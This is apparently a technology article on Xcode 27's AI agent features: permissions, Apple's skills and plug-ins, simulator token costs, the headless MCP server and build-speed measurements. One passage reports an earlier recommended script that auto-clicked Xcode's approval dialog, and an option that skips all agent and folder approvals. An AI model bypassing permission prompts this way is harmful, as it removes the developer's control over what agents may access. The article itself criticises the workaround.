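Apple's instructions for Gemini tell it to avoid terminal commands such as `ls` and `find` for learning about a project, because the developer may have to approve each one. This addresses Gui Rambo's complaint in February that agents forgot they were inside Xcode. Another beta user, who describes the episode in *Xcode 27 Beta 1*, took the instructions to mean that an agent without permissions would ask for them. The user deleted all the agent's permissions as a precaution, and its tool for listing files failed. Developers who want to restrict an agent should probably remove permissions one at a time and test the agent after each removal.

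In *Prise en main de Xcode 27*, a hands-on article for the French site MacGeneration, Furno (2026) described the release as Apple's adaptation to "vibe coding", in which people make software by describing it to a model. He wrote that Apple had taken AI much further than in earlier versions, and that Xcode matters more now that so many inexperienced people are starting to make apps. Some experienced developers dislike this focus on AI. In a later forum post titled "Please deslopify Xcode", one developer wrote that the buttons for generating code remain visible even after the AI features are turned off, and asked Apple for a fast, stable editor instead.

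### Plug-ins and Apple's skills

In February, Swift with Majid taught readers to link their skill folders by hand. In Xcode 27, a plug-in can install skills, MCP servers, subagents and ACP agents together from a page in the Intelligence settings. GitHub and Figma, which makes a design tool, were the first companies to offer plug-ins, according to MacTech's *Apple accelerates app development with new intelligence frameworks and advanced tools* (2026).

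Developers who still add MCP servers by hand can find that Xcode appears to rewrite their configuration file. A Codex user suspected this in February. In *Xcode 27 disabling MCP server after startup*, another developer reports that the server started and appeared in the list, but when an agent tried to use it, Xcode seemed to change `enabled = true` to `enabled = false`.

Xcode 27 also comes with skills written by Apple, on subjects such as SwiftUI, accessibility and translation. Xcode chooses a suitable skill for each prompt, or the developer can pick one by typing a slash. Developers who prefer another harness can use the skills with agents outside Xcode.

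Max Seelemann is one of them. He criticized the chat assistant in 2025 for lacking command-line access. In October 2026 he still found Xcode's agent features inferior to Claude Code in the terminal, but he wanted Apple's translation skill. *Using Xcode 27’s localization skills over MCP* (Seelemann, 2026) describes the skill's instructions on how to find out where the app uses a phrase, which existing terms to keep and when a language needs separate plural forms. The skill includes 56 style guides for languages and their variants. The German one, for example, requires "Das neue iPhone von Apple" instead of "Apples neues iPhone".

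Xcode's tools for editing translations require this skill, yet Apple's command for exporting skills leaves it out. Seelemann's solution is another command, which starts Claude Code with everything Apple supplies:

```bash
claude --plugin-dir $(xcrun agent plugin path --plugin-format claude)
```

The part in parentheses makes Xcode print the location of a plug-in folder, from which Claude Code loads the skills and Xcode's MCP server. Since early November, Anthropic's official plug-in directory has also listed the package, with Apple as its author. Crosley counted 16 skills in the package on Xcode 27.2.

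If Claude Agent wrote better SwiftUI in the first beta because of Apple's guidance, developers can now get most of that benefit in the terminal.

### What it costs to operate the simulator

With Xcode 27, an agent can start a simulator, install the app, tap through it and take screenshots. It can also turn the Digital Crown of a simulated Apple Watch or move through an Apple TV app with the remote. This lets the agent detect on its own, for example, that a button leads to the wrong screen.

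van der Lee (2026), in *Xcode 27 MCP*, examined how this works in Xcode 27.1 and why it uses so many tokens. He had expected screenshots to be the cause. A full-size one costs about 1,500 tokens, and it stays in the agent's context for the rest of the session. But Xcode returns only the locations of a screenshot, a log and a text file that describes the screen, and it tells the agent to use the text. For a Save button, a line in this format might be:

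```
Button, {{20.0, 100.0}, {200.0, 40.0}}, label: 'Save', hitPoint: {120.0, 120.0}
```

The first two numbers give the button's corner and the next two its size. The last pair is its center, so the agent sends `t 120 120` to tap it. This is much more reliable than guessing a position from a picture.

The file is long because it describes everything on the screen, including containers that the user never sees. A simple list with a tab bar took 121 lines and about 10 KB. At roughly four characters per token, that is 2,500 tokens, more than the screenshot uses. The agent has to read a new file after every action, so a check with 20 taps could add 50,000 tokens, which the model then processes again on each later turn. Xcode instructs the main agent to leave this work to a subagent, which keeps the files out of the main conversation but still uses the tokens. The definitions of all 54 tools can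 add another 20,000 tokens if the agent loads them at the start.

Van der Lee found that his own product, RocketSim, gave the agent about one-seventh as much text per action. He has an interest in that comparison, but anyone can check the size of Xcode's file. The easiest way to reduce the text is to ask the agent to do less. A prompt to open one screen and confirm one result needs a few taps, while a prompt to "try out the app" could need dozens. For questions about layout, a preview is usually enough.

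### Novichkov's reading-list app

The fifth beta of Xcode 27 added the background server that lets outside agents use Xcode's tools without an open project. *Headless Xcode* (Novichkov, 2026) describes a test of it on 13 August, in which Novichkov quit Xcode and used Claude Code to make a small reading-list app. The agent had to create the project, build it, render previews and check the app's behavior in the simulator.

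He first turned the server on, which requires an administrator's password, and started it:

```bash
sudo xcrun mcp-server enable
xcrun mcp-server start
```

Next he registered the server in a file inside the project. The entry specifies the beta version of Xcode, so the agent used the beta while his other work stayed on the stable version. He then exported ten of Apple's skills into the project's `.claude/skills` folder, including one on operating devices and one on SwiftUI. The export was the only step that opened Xcode's window. The destination has to be a full path, because Xcode performs the export and may resolve a relative path from the wrong folder. Claude Code finds both the server and the skills if the developer starts it in the project's folder.

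The agent's first request then required two approvals. One allowed the agent, which Xcode recognizes by its code signature, to use every tool on the server. The other covered a folder and every Xcode project inside it. The folder approval lasts until the developer revokes it, unless the developer limits it to 24 hours. Approving one project's folder is therefore better than approving a folder that holds all of the developer's projects.

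This is an improvement for people who use agents in the terminal. In April, *Using Xcode MCP with Claude Code* (2026) had recommended a script that watched for Xcode's approval dialog and clicked Allow. The dialog gave no protection when a script answered it, and a lasting approval for one folder is safer and less trouble. Novichkov also describes an option, `--unsafe-always-allow-all-agents`, that skips both approvals. Despite its name, it covers folders as well as agents, so any program on the Mac could work on any Xcode project within reach. An icon in the menu bar turns red as a warning.

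A new sample app is an easy case, and the server was still an early preview when Xcode 27 came out. Crosley later ran into a serious fault on Xcode 27.2. With the server turned on, exporting the skills launched a hidden copy of Xcode that stopped at its welcome screen, and the export hung indefinitely without an error message. Claude Code also got stuck this way after connecting to a hidden copy. The command `pgrep -lx Xcode` reveals such copies. Crosley thinks opening Xcode normally once after each update should prevent the fault, though he had not confirmed this. Until Apple fixes it, the server is a poor choice for overnight builds.

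### Xcode 27 since September

Apple followed Xcode 27 with version 27.1 on 15 October and 27.2 on 29 October. In late November, 27.2 was still the current version, and a second beta of 27.3 had added GitHub Copilot to the built-in agents. All these versions require a Mac with Apple silicon and macOS 26.6 or later. Updating macOS can also force developers to move to Xcode 27. In *Xcode 27*, Tsai's collection of reactions to the release, Christian Beer reports that a translation file stopped his app from building in Xcode 27, and that he could not check it in Xcode 26, which does not run on macOS 27.

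Most of the other complaints Tsai collected are about the editor, such as a broken keyboard shortcut and a dark theme that now darkens the whole application. The worst report about agents came from the user whose copy of Xcode crashed whenever Claude requested permission.

The October and November reports from named developers mostly describe work outside Xcode. Leth began with Xcode's own agent but moved to the Claude Code app for the Mac, where he uses the simulator pane, Apple's command-line tools, a few Swift skills and his own hooks. He has released two of his three apps. Antoine van der Lee had long let his agents build with xcodebuild, and in November he measured whether Xcode's server would be faster.

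van der Lee (2026), in *Xcode MCP vs xcodebuild*, used the project for RocketSim, which has about 200 targets. He ran both tools on Xcode 27.2, waited before each build until the Mac was mostly idle, and discarded 20 of 123 runs because another agent had interfered. Xcode's server was faster in all seven situations he tried. A build from scratch fell from 92.2 to 82.8 seconds, and a build that stopped at an error fell from 31.6 to 21.6. The typical saving was 4 to 9 seconds, whatever the size of the job, so the compiler itself was no faster. An agent that builds 50 times a day would save somewhere between three and seven and a half minutes.

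Van der Lee's measurements cast doubt on one of Crosley's reasons for preferring MobileBuildMCP, that it builds faster than Apple's server. MobileBuildMCP runs xcodebuild, so it is unlikely to be faster than xcodebuild alone, though its other advantages remain. He also warns that switching between the two tools is slow, so a project should probably use one of them for all its builds.

In late November, Crosley still advised starting with Claude Code and MobileBuildMCP. He uses the agents inside Xcode for small edits to one or two files, but he formed that habit with Xcode 26 and says he has not compared Xcode 27's agents with Claude Code on the same task. His advice therefore gives developers who already work in Xcode no strong reason to leave it.

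Crosley is more convincing about the precautions. Agents in Xcode can now change build settings and entitlements, and his Claude Code hook cannot stop them. He advises developers to check that Xcode 27's optional file access control is turned on in the Intelligence settings. Xcode 27.2 also introduced a JSON-based project format that may be easier for agents to edit safely, but Crosley has not yet released an app with it.

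He also recommends naming the new iOS 27 frameworks in the instruction file, since models trained before June 2026 do not know them.
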